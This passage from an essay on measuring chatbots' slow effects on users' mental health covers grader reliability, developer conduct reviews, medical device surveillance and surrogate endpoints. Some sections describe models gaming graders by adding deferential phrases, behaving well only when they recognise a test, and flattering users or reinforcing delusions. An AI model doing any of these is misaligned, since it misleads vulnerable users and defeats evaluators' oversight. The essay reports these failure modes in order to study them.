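If a single grader's reliability is 0.31, averaging five graders' scores raises it to 0.69, and averaging ten raises it to 0.82. These figures hold only if graders differ at random. But Jafari and colleagues found consistent differences between graders, of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They argue that averaging the scores of clinicians with incompatible philosophies gives a compromise that none of them would defend.

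That objection is weaker when a developer only wants to know which of two versions is better. If the same people grade both versions, a harsh grader marks both down and the harshness cancels out. Differences in philosophy still affect the comparison, though. If the new version recommends professional help sooner, one psychiatrist may think it has improved and another that it has got worse, and someone at the company has to decide which to follow.

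Model graders are much cheaper than clinicians and at least consistent. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a model that used the same rubric as a group of clinicians matched their consensus on suicide risk in the large majority of cases. In the audit framework, the model's ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of individual clinicians, higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. This doesn't make the model a better judge than a clinician. Individual clinicians' ratings are noisy, so even a grader that always gave the average clinician's rating would correlate at only about 0.64 with any one clinician's ratings.

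Model graders also make mistakes that a good overall score can hide. In Moore's study, the model was right about 69 of the 81 messages it flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it flagged as violent. Sharma and colleagues compared their grader's ratings of 50 conversations with one person's. The ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are too few to show whether the grader wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand, and estimates of rare failures depend on that error rate.

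### Learning to please the grader

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI made much more use of conduct review in its work on sensitive conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating the models' replies, and advising on the approach. OpenAI and outside experts developed detailed guides to good and bad conduct, which the company used to train the October 2025 version of GPT-5 and to measure how well it did. The table shows how much the rate of undesired replies fell, as measured by three methods. The middle column comes from the pass rates OpenAI published.

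| Kind of conversation | Clinicians' grades, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Estimate for real use, compared with the August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 94% | about 80% |

The first row is odd because the clinicians' figure is less than half the automated one. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the original GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the October version should show a bigger improvement over GPT-4o than over the original GPT-5.

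Disagreement among the clinicians explains some of this gap. Graders who each got 15% of their answers wrong at random would agree about 75% of the time, close to what OpenAI reports. They would record the automated test's drop in failure rate from 73% to 8% as a drop from 66% to 21%, a 69% reduction, which is still well above 39%. The test conversations may also have exaggerated the new model's improvement. OpenAI picked ones that were likely to produce bad replies, and if it picked them because the earlier GPT-5 had failed on them, almost any different model would do better.

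It's also possible that the model learned the content of the guides more thoroughly than what clinicians care about. OpenAI could find out by asking clinicians and the automated grader to rate the same replies from all three models. The clinicians did see a large improvement, so the training did more than teach the model to pass an automated test.

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's grader sometimes rated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained against this grader would soon learn to add the phrase. Ruth's assistant could keep telling her that her sister is a liar and end each reply by assuring her that the decision is hers.

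They also tested whether an ordinary reward model would discourage this kind of conduct. They wrote 360 prompts likely to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to select among them. Selecting from more replies hardly changed the share of selected replies that were disempowering, so a developer who wants less of this conduct would have to add a signal that targets it and protect that signal from gaming.

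The obvious protection is to keep some graders and test conversations out of training, and outside evaluators can help with this. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation Transluce published *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation*, which covered 77 model versions from eight developers. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users in crisis, many of them difficult edge cases, and had automated judges grade the replies for 14 behaviours. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

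This is good evidence that conduct has improved, because the developers hadn't trained on the test. However, Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for programmers, where they may have behaved differently than in the consumer apps. The test will be weaker evidence next time, because Transluce has published its invented users, rubrics and transcripts so that others can check its work, and any developer can now train on them.

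A model might also behave well only when it recognises a test. The audit researchers found no case of the chatbot recognising that it was talking to an automated auditor, and the clinicians rated most of the simulated conversations as plausible or better. This is reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing grades on tests with grades on real conversations would be a better check, but only the developer has enough real conversations to do it.

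### A pattern over two hundred evenings

Most conduct reviews cover far less interaction than Ruth's problem involves. In Moore's study, the model received one message and the three before it. Sharma and colleagues graded whole conversations, but privacy rules prevented them from linking one to the next. Phang and colleagues warn that harm from repeated use may not occur within any single conversation, and may not be visible in the conversations at all.

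Reading whole conversations solves part of the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that in most groups of conversations with distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The user suggested something, the assistant confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. A reviewer who read only the last reply might miss this.

Detecting harm that builds across separate conversations requires some kind of memory. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one approach, in which a model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can consult these notes for a limited time when a later conversation raises a serious concern. In tests where the danger became clear only across several conversations, safe replies rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes don't cover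 a quarrel that slowly gets worse, and it isn't clear that they should, since most people wouldn't want a company to keep notes on their families.

Phang and colleagues linked the classifiers' yes-or-no results to an internal user number without storing the conversations for the study, then calculated whether each person's rate of yes results rose or fell over up to three months. Most people's rates stayed flat or fell, but a small group's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something in those people's lives had caused the increases.

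Ruth's developer could do the same by checking only whether the assistant endorsed the user's view of someone it had heard about only from her. One such endorsement would mean little, but endorsements on 180 evenings out of 200 would give a reviewer good reason to look more closely, even if every reply had passed. The developer would still need to decide how many is too many. Existing standards describe bad replies and bad conversations, and nobody has much basis for writing one that covers six months of conversations.

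Even this method would miss the kind of harm that the trial by Zhao and colleagues points to, in which an assistant takes the place of small exchanges with other people.

### Guesses about harm

A standard for conduct contains predictions about what is good for people, some better founded than others. Transluce developed its 14 behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts, and describes half of them as having a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half are exploratory, such as helping with a story about suicide when details suggest the user may be writing about himself. Refusing could protect him, or it could deprive him of a way to express something he can't say directly.

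Anthropic's standard also relies on a philosophical position. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their own values, so they mark an assistant down for acting as the judge of right and wrong. Plenty of people would disagree. People who ask a priest or a grandmother whether they behaved badly usually want an answer, and may be better off for getting one. The researchers acknowledge that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, which is partly why they say their ratings measure only the potential for disempowerment.

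They also looked for signs that this potential had led to actual harm, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently acted on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. These figures are probably underestimates, since users who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. They also come from a model classifying what users typed, so they are closer to a review of conduct than to a measurement of outcomes.

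Guesses are easier to defend when the harm would be immediate and severe. Reviewers can mark down a reply that gives a suicidal person a method without waiting for a year-long study. Randomised trials can support other items, as Ibrahim and colleagues' trial does for unearned agreement. Whether good grades predict later well-being more generally is a separate question, which Phang and colleagues list for future research.

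Ruth's conversations fall in the part of the standard with the least evidence. Until recently, most tests of this kind concerned emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that also covers everyday problems such as a difficult relationship. Their involvement should make reviewers' expectations clearer and more realistic, but experts can share a mistaken belief. In the early 1990s, a panel of practitioners would probably have given high marks to psychological debriefing, which turned out not to prevent PTSD.

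## How medical device surveillance finds slow harms

Expert reviewers have approved artificial hips that later destroyed the muscle around them. Medical device regulators know this can happen, so they judge each product twice. Before it goes on sale, they or an approved inspection body review its design, manufacture and test results, much as a developer can review a chatbot's conduct before release. Afterwards, they collect safety evidence from patients, which they call *post-market surveillance*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says new safety problems may emerge once more people use a device in everyday conditions.

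Much depends on what regulators learn after a medical device goes on sale, because the review beforehand is often light. In the United States, the maker of a new kind of high-risk device has to show in a clinical trial that the device is safe and effective. Most devices take a shorter route called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), an investigation for the *BMJ*, put the share taking this route at 90%.

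### Tools for finding harm after a sale

The simplest tool is the *adverse event report*. Makers have to tell the FDA about certain injuries and malfunctions, doctors and patients may do so, and the agency collects the reports in a database called MAUDE. Reports cost little and can reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. But they don't show how many people used the device without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. In 2008, makers sent the FDA 883 reports about balloon catheters used to open heart arteries, and in 2011 they sent 1,942 (Polisena, Forster and colleagues, 2013, *Post-marketing surveillance in the published medical and grey literature*). The catheters may have become more dangerous, but doctors may also have used more of them, or makers may have become more careful about reporting.

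Even a complete set of reports would be hard to interpret when the harm is common for other reasons. In the earlier example, an assistant raises the share of users who become lonelier from 100 in 1,000 to 101. If everyone who became lonelier among its ten million users sent in a report, the developer would receive 1,010,000 reports, and the assistant would have caused the loneliness in about 1% of those cases.

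Someone also has to suspect the device before reporting it, which is less likely when harm is slow. The Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, a chapter from an inquiry into medical devices, describes an Australian man who received a metal hip in June 2007 and fell ill eighteen months later. Neither he nor his doctor suspected the hip until they saw news coverage of it.

A *registry* records every operation of a given kind, including those that go well, and so supplies the missing denominator. Australia's joint replacement registry began collecting data in 1999 and covered the whole country by 2002. According to *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement*, the registry's staff check the data hospitals submit against health department records, so it captures almost all hip operations. The main outcome is *revision*, a second operation to replace part of the implant. Stephen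 Graves, the registry's director, told Cohen that he likes this measure because nobody can argue about whether a revision happened.

Regulators can also order a maker to follow a group of patients after the device goes on sale. Resnic and Majithia (2017) argue that the FDA's mandatory studies are expensive and that there is little evidence they work. They would spend the money on national registries and computer systems that monitor those registries continuously. They are not neutral, because they helped to build one of these systems, but they point to a real gap in the evidence.

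They prefer *active surveillance*, the FDA's term for continuously generating information about how a device performs and what happens to patients in routine care. In practice, a computer recalculates the risk each time new records arrive and raises an alert when the device does significantly worse than competing devices.

### A hip that wore out

Artificial hips usually have a metal ball that turns in a plastic cup. The best-known early design did well at five and ten years, but after about fifteen years the plastic broke down more often, according to *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*. Young, active patients could expect to outlive their implants, so makers tried metal cups, which in theory would hardly wear at all.

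DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling a metal-on-metal hip implant called the Articular Surface Replacement, or ASR, in 2003. In the resurfacing version, the surgeon put a metal cap over the top of the patient's thigh bone, and in the total replacement version, the surgeon removed the top of the bone. Both versions used the same metal cup. In many patients, the metal surfaces wore quickly and shed particles that inflamed and destroyed the surrounding tissue.

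| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | DePuy starts selling the ASR in Europe and Australia, where the rules require no tests in patients |
| 2005 | The designer of a rival hip publicly criticises the shape of the cup |
| 2006 | The Australian registry reports more revisions than with the rival hip, but the difference is not statistically significant |
| September 2007 | The registry tells the Australian regulator that the resurfacing version is an outlier |
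| September 2008 | The registry reports that the total replacement is an outlier too |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both versions in Australia |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide |

*What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) defines an outlier as an implant with more than twice the revision rate of comparable implants, by a statistically significant margin. In the 2007 data, 5.16% of the resurfaced hips needed revision within two years, compared with an expected rate of about 1% a year.

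This finding came about four years after the launch, and most of that delay was probably unavoidable once the hip was on sale. A researcher who studied the ASR told Cohen that problems in some patients first emerged about two years after the operation. Surgeons also had to implant enough of the hips for a difference to be detectable.

The next three years are harder to excuse. DePuy argued that surgeons were putting the implant in badly, and proposed to train them. The Australian regulator's expert group thought this plausible and approved the training. But the registry could test whether surgical technique was a confounder. If poor technique were responsible, surgeons who did the operation often should have had lower failure rates than those who did it rarely. The two groups had the same failure rate, so Graves and his colleagues concluded that the device was at fault. Graves says the registry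 warned the regulator and DePuy 17 times between 2007 and 2009.

The expert group did not meet between June 2008 and December 2009, while the regulator reviewed how it handled the registry's data. By then, about 30 implants with high revision rates were waiting for the group to consider them. The group then agreed that the ASR should be taken off the market, which DePuy was already arranging.

Reacting faster to every warning would also have had drawbacks. By the time of the inquiry, the registry had identified 76 devices with high revision rates, and only 15 of them had left the market after review. The regulator told the inquiry that many of the others were useful to some patients. That may be true, but an agency this slow might also have kept some bad devices on sale.

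Adverse event reports contributed little. The maker eventually sent the Australian regulator 401 reports about the ASR, but only 69 arrived before the withdrawal. Some of this delay was to be expected, because hips kept failing after 2009 and patients returned to their doctors after the publicity. Still, a regulator relying on the maker's reports would have seen a much smaller problem than the registry showed.

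People who judged the design found the fault early. Derek McMinn, who designed the rival hip, argued in 2005 that the ASR's cup was too shallow and would wear faster, and later studies of failed implants supported him. But companies often criticise one another's products, and McMinn had an obvious interest in the outcome. The revision rates gave people without his expertise a reason to believe him.

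The American experience suggests that a fairly short trial could have prevented much of the harm. The FDA treated resurfacing as a new technique and required a clinical trial. After two years, 4.9% of patients with the ASR had fractures, although experienced surgeons should see no more than 1% a year. DePuy withdrew its application in 2009. The total replacement, which used the same cup, went on sale in the United States through the 510(k) route without such a trial.

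Regulators could also have learned more from the cup that both versions of the ASR hip shared. The total replacement became an outlier a year after the resurfacing version, and Graves told the inquiry that nobody connected the two at first. Of the roughly 5,600 Australians who received an ASR, 4,410 had the total replacement. By six years, surgeons had revised 13.6% of the total replacements and 11.1% of the resurfaced hips. About 93,000 people worldwide had received one version or the other. *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) gives a revision rate of 44% at ten years, against a British guideline of less than 5%.

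### A closure device checked every three months

Cardiologists often open a blocked heart artery by threading a thin tube up from an artery in the groin. A *vascular closure device* then seals the hole where the tube went in. In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017) tested active surveillance on one such device, the Mynx, which they already suspected of causing more complications than others.

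*Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, by Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, describes how a program called DELTA monitored a device called the Mynx using an American registry of heart procedures. Every three months, DELTA took in the latest records. It used 15 facts about each patient and procedure, such as age, diabetes and whether the procedure was an emergency, to estimate how likely the doctor was to choose a Mynx. This estimate is called a *propensity score*. DELTA then paired each Mynx patient with someone who had nearly the same score but had received a different device, and compared the rates of complications in the two groups.

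Repeatedly testing data as it accumulates makes false alarms more likely. Even if the devices were equally safe, eleven quarterly checks at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about a fifth of the time. The researchers therefore used a correction that required very strong evidence at the early checks and less at the later ones.

Among 73,124 Mynx patients treated between January 2011 and September 2013, 1.2% had bleeding or another complication at the artery, compared with 0.8% of the matched patients. The first alerts came within twelve months. Resnic and colleagues then found the same differences in a separate sample of 48,992 patients from later years, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

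Confounding is still possible. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017) summarises an editorial, which points out that doctors may have chosen the Mynx for arteries that were harder to close, and that the device takes practice to use. The registry also didn't record exactly where the doctor punctured the artery, so the matching couldn't account for it.

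The usual formula for comparing two groups shows how different the two detection problems were. The revision rates for resurfaced hips are from the Australian registry, as quoted in *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*.

| | ASR resurfacing hip | Mynx closure device |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Revision within five years | Complication before leaving hospital |
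| Rate with this device | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| Rate with comparable devices | 4% | 0.8% |
| Patients needed in each group | About 220 | About 9,700 |
| Wait for each patient's result | Up to five years | Usually days |

The harm from the hip was much larger than that from the Mynx device, so researchers needed far fewer patients to detect it. But each patient's result took years because the hips wore out slowly, and adding patients would not have shortened the wait. Doctors used about 6,600 Mynx devices every three months, so the researchers could quickly gather a sample large enough to detect a small difference.

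Surveillance of the closure device looks less successful when counted from the device's launch. The first Mynx received FDA approval in May 2007, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2014), and monitoring began in January 2011. The alert came that autumn, more than four years after approval, which is about as long as the ASR took to become an outlier. Majithia and colleagues reran the analysis with records going back to July 2009 and found that the alert could have come a year earlier. Doctors used 24,949 Mynx devices during that year.

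Resnic and colleagues' study also ended at the alert, but the worst delays with the hip implant came afterwards. Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall at the earlier alert could have avoided about 1,000 complications, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what a regulator should do when an alert appears. They recommend choosing thresholds in advance and acting on weaker evidence when the possible harm is death than when it is a bruise.

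### AI devices already in clinics

The FDA has cleared more than a thousand devices that use AI, and their record shows what surveillance catches in software. About 78% are for radiology, so most of them help doctors with medical images rather than give people advice.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

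Early recalls may mean that makers launch these products too soon, as Lee and colleagues suspect, but they may also reflect which problems the surveillance system can detect. A doctor can catch a wrong measurement by comparing it with another test. If a device slowly made doctors worse at reading scans themselves, nobody would have a specific faulty result to report.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also examined adverse event reports. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The researchers searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers had published in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 826 devices. Makers had nevertheless recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of all the recalled devices. A lack of reports is therefore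 poor evidence that an AI device is safe.

Many of the devices also underwent little testing. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that makers had reported clinical performance studies for about half of the devices at the time of approval, and that only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Evidence about what happens to patients is rarer still, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports.

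It isn't clear how much the lack of testing contributes to recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. In Ren's data, makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, the clearest remaining link was between recalls and missing information about studies. Devices missing that information had an estimated 39% higher rate of recall, with a plausible range from 16% lower to 252% higher. Ren and colleagues present this as support for their hypothesis, but the support is weak because the range includes no difference.

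They adjusted for whether a device had already generated safety reports, which may have hidden part of a real effect. Poor testing could lead to a recall by letting through faults that people then report. On the other hand, recalls also reflect how carefully a maker looks for faults, which neither group of researchers could measure.

Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so their figures leave out faults that a maker quietly fixed in the next version. Chatbot developers routinely change their products this way.

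### Rules that reach chatbots

Device regulation depends heavily on what a product is for. On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) limits the subject to products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair opened by saying the meeting would not focus on widely available generative AI tools. Ruth's assistant offers general advice and makes no medical claims, so it would fall outside the discussion however much it affected her mental health.

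Psychiatric Times' *FDA Committee Meets on Generative AI Digital Mental Health Devices* (2025) lists long-term use among the committee's concerns. But the committee only gives advice, and its meeting created no duties for developers. Sidley Austin's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) described the FDA as just beginning to develop its rules for such products. *Paranoid Android*, a bulletin the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory wrote after the meeting, still treats it as an open question whether mental health chatbots should count as medical devices. The FDA does not regulate most AI mental health tools, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*.

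The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general duty of surveillance. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. However, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

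Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital laws, lists the monitoring and reporting duties for AI in certain regulated products as in force since 2 August 2026. The later date of August 2028 is probably correct, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives it in its account of the adopted amendment.

The amendment also changed what the monitoring duty requires. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission's original proposal dropped a compulsory common format for monitoring plans, and the Commission promised guidance instead. Providers therefore have more freedom to choose measures that suit their products, but their results may be harder to compare.

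None of this is likely to cover Ruth's assistant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about jobs, education and credit, but not personal advice from a general-purpose chatbot. An AI therapist could be high-risk if it counted as a medical device, so European law has much the same gap as American law.

California has gone further with chatbots themselves through SB 243, its companion chatbot law of 13 October 2025. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the law's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. That might include Ruth's assistant, although the law has several exemptions.

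The law already requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue. From 1 July 2027, operators will also have to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their procedures and how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The office will publish data from the reports. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal points out that the law doesn't suggest any.

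A count of referrals has the same weakness as the catheter reports. If an operator reports twice as many referrals in 2028 as in 2027, its chatbot may have made users more desperate, gained more users, or become better at recognising despair. The operator could at least publish its number of users too, but the report would still cover only what the chatbot did, not what happened to the person afterwards. The law therefore gives the public some evidence about how chatbots act in emergencies, but almost none about their slow effects.

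### What a chatbot registry could copy

A hip registry works because hospitals record which implant each patient received. A chatbot developer can similarly record which version produced each message, but a chatbot registry would also need each developer to give its versions stable names and say what changed between them.

A single version of an AI system may not last long enough to study, but researchers can combine versions. Majithia and colleagues grouped closure devices that worked the same way into families to get larger samples. A registry could group versions of an assistant that shared the same training on how to handle a user's account of a quarrel. The ASR is a good argument for tracking shared parts. If two companies build companion apps on the same underlying model, a problem with one app is a reason to check the other.

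A chatbot registry could also copy how Resnic and colleagues chose a comparison group. They compared patients who had received different closure devices, rather than patients with and without one. All of these patients had needed the hole in their artery closed. Similarly, the registry could compare people who seek personal advice from one assistant with people who seek it from another. This would remove much of the confounding from people's reasons for asking a machine for advice. However, the users of different products would still differ, and the comparison would miss any harm that all assistants cause.

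Developers can choose at random who receives a new version, which device makers usually can't do. Suppose 1% of an assistant's ten million users agreed to a short survey each quarter, and the developer had randomly given half of them the new version. With 50,000 people in each group, a single survey could reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 10.5% in the share who had become lonelier. Repeated checks would need a correction like the one for the Mynx, and people who refused the survey might be affected differently.

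Reports should also go to someone other than the developer. DePuy had heard from surgeons about damaged tissue since 2007, and Cohen describes internal emails in which managers hoped to blame surgical technique. The Australian registry mattered because the company did not control it. A chatbot developer holds nearly all the evidence about its product, so an outside body would need a law requiring the developer to share it. Somebody would also have to decide in advance what result would make the developer change or withdraw a version. Otherwise, the dispute could last as long as the one over the hip implant.

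### What it would lack

A developer can change an assistant overnight without telling anyone, whereas a hip implant stays the same after the operation. If the developer released a new version every six weeks, Ruth's assistant would go through about 35 versions in the four years it took the ASR to become an outlier, and six in the nine months it took the Mynx to trigger a lasting alert. The developer can withdraw a bad version in a day, and nobody needs surgery. But the registry couldn't attribute a slow effect on Ruth to any one version.

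Medical registries also depend on staff who record what happens. A patient whose hip fails has to go back to a hospital, where someone fills in a form, but nobody records that Ruth has stopped ringing her friends. A registry for AI systems could track hospital admissions or suicide attempts, which health services already record, but these are rare and would miss most of the slow effects. It would have to measure loneliness through surveys, and would lose participants as the year-long studies did. Loneliness is also a matter of degree, so a company could dispute the measure more easily than DePuy could dispute a second operation.

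Many people use several chatbots at once. Ruth might discuss her sister with one assistant, write emails with another and talk to a companion app at weekends. Each developer would see only her use of its own product and would list her in its registry as a light user, even if she spent three hours a night across all three. The survey would have to ask about all of them, but people are not very good at remembering how long they spend on their phones.

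Privacy is harder to protect than it was for closure devices. The heart registry removed patients' names before the analysis, and the matching needed only 15 medical and procedural facts. Ruth's conversations would identify her, and probably her sister too, even with the names removed. California's reports leave out anything that identifies users, so nobody can use them to follow a person from one year to the next. A registry might need much less than the transcripts. The developer could send it a code for each consenting user, the versions she had used and a summary of reviewers' grades, and the registry could add her survey answers.

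## Early measures that stand in for late outcomes

A chatbot registry like the ones that track artificial hips would still produce evidence late. Developers could act sooner by relying on an early surrogate measure, but only after testing that it predicts the late outcome.

The surrogate might be something about the user, such as whether Ruth has seen a friend by the second week, or a reviewer's grade for the assistant's conduct. A conduct grade that passed such a test would be especially useful, because the developer could review replies this week and have a fair idea of how users would be doing next year.

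### What a surrogate has to do

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in 1989. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, he wanted a test for any effect of a treatment on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome as well. Let W be the treatment (for Ruth, the old or new version of the assistant), S the surrogate and Y the late outcome. His two main conditions are then

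P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

The first condition is much stricter than the second, which only requires S to predict Y. Under the first, W must add no information about Y once S is known. If S is a conduct grade, users whose assistants earned the same grade must do equally well on average, whichever version they used. Prentice also required that any effect on S change the average risk of Y. He wrote his conditions for rates of illness or death over time, but the same logic applies to loneliness.

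Researchers often check a looser version of Prentice's criteria, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applies to a drug for multiple sclerosis. The treatment must improve both the surrogate and the late outcome, the two must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the late outcome must stop being statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. The last check is too easy to pass, since almost any effect stops being significant in a small enough study. The procedure also requires data on late outcomes for at least one treatment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

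### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, a warning sign of death from heart trouble. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, so a steadier heartbeat seemed a sensible stand-in for survival. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether the drugs prevented sudden deaths.

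CAST's researchers assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial after following patients for an average of ten months because those on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 4.5 times (*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*). A second trial, of another drug, also ended early in 1992 because more patients were dying on it.

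The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as intended, but they could also cause fatal rhythms, a danger that counting extra beats didn't capture. Prentice's first condition therefore failed. Patients whose hearts were steady because of a drug had worse prospects than those with steady hearts without it.

For Ruth, feeling calmer after a conversation could be a similar surrogate. Calm people may do better on average, but an assistant can calm her by telling her that her sister is to blame.

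*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, to patients with heart conditions the trial hadn't studied. A surrogate may fail in one group of patients and work in another.

### Better on the surrogate, worse in the end

Statisticians call it a *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate have better outcomes, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. In an invented example, a developer gives 1,000 users the old version of an assistant and another 1,000 a new version that encourages them to see their friends.

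| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a friend by the second week | 400 | 600 |
| Lonelier after six months, among those who saw a friend | 10% | 15% |
| Lonelier after six months, among those who did not | 20% | 25% |
| Lonelier after six months, in total | 160 | 190 |

In both groups, people who saw a friend were less likely to become lonelier, and the new version got 200 more people to see one. A developer who knew only the old version's rates would expect the number of people who became lonelier to fall to 140 (10% of 600 plus 20% of 400). Instead it rose to 190, because the new version also did something, such as keeping people talking until midnight, that added five percentage points to everyone's risk.

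*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with a better surrogate must do at least as well as others on the same treatment, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate, and people with the same surrogate value must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. The new version meets the first two conditions but fails the third, which is the one the developer can't check without late outcomes from people who used the new version.

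The surrogate paradox can also occur without a hidden side effect. Suppose that seeing a friend lowers the risk of loneliness by ten percentage points for 800 users but raises it by ten points for the other 200, whose friends often start quarrels. On average, seeing a friend lowers the risk by six points. If the new version persuades 100 of those 200 users, and nobody else, to see a friend, it will make about ten more people lonely, even though all it does is encourage something that is good for people on average. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that knowing the surrogate has a good average effect does not rule out the paradox.

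Reversals like this seem to be uncommon in online products. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that short-term and long-term effects usually point the same way, and that published reports exaggerate reversals because reversals are interesting. Microsoft once looked for an experiment whose significant result later became significant in the other direction, and couldn't find one.

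Many of the exceptions involve the quality of content, though, which is not very reassuring for chatbots. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Flattery could plausibly also increase use at first and reduce it later. The platforms also mostly measured whether people kept using the product, so their experience is weak evidence of how often early and late effects on well-being differ.

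### Combining several early measures

A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction. They start with older data on people whose early measures S, background characteristics X and late outcome Y are all available, and use these to estimate

h(s, x) = the average of Y among people with S = s and X = x

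They then take a new experiment in which only the early results have arrived, and use h to predict each participant's late outcome. The estimated long-term effect is

effect = (average of h in the treatment group) − (average of h in the control group)

This works under three assumptions. Assignment to the treatment must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for background. The early measures must together meet Prentice's first condition, which is more plausible for several measures than for one. People with the same early measures and background must have the same average outcome in the older data as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption *comparability*, and say earlier writers on surrogates relied on it without stating it.

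Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people had been randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points. They hid Riverside's late results and tried to predict them from the county's early results and the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

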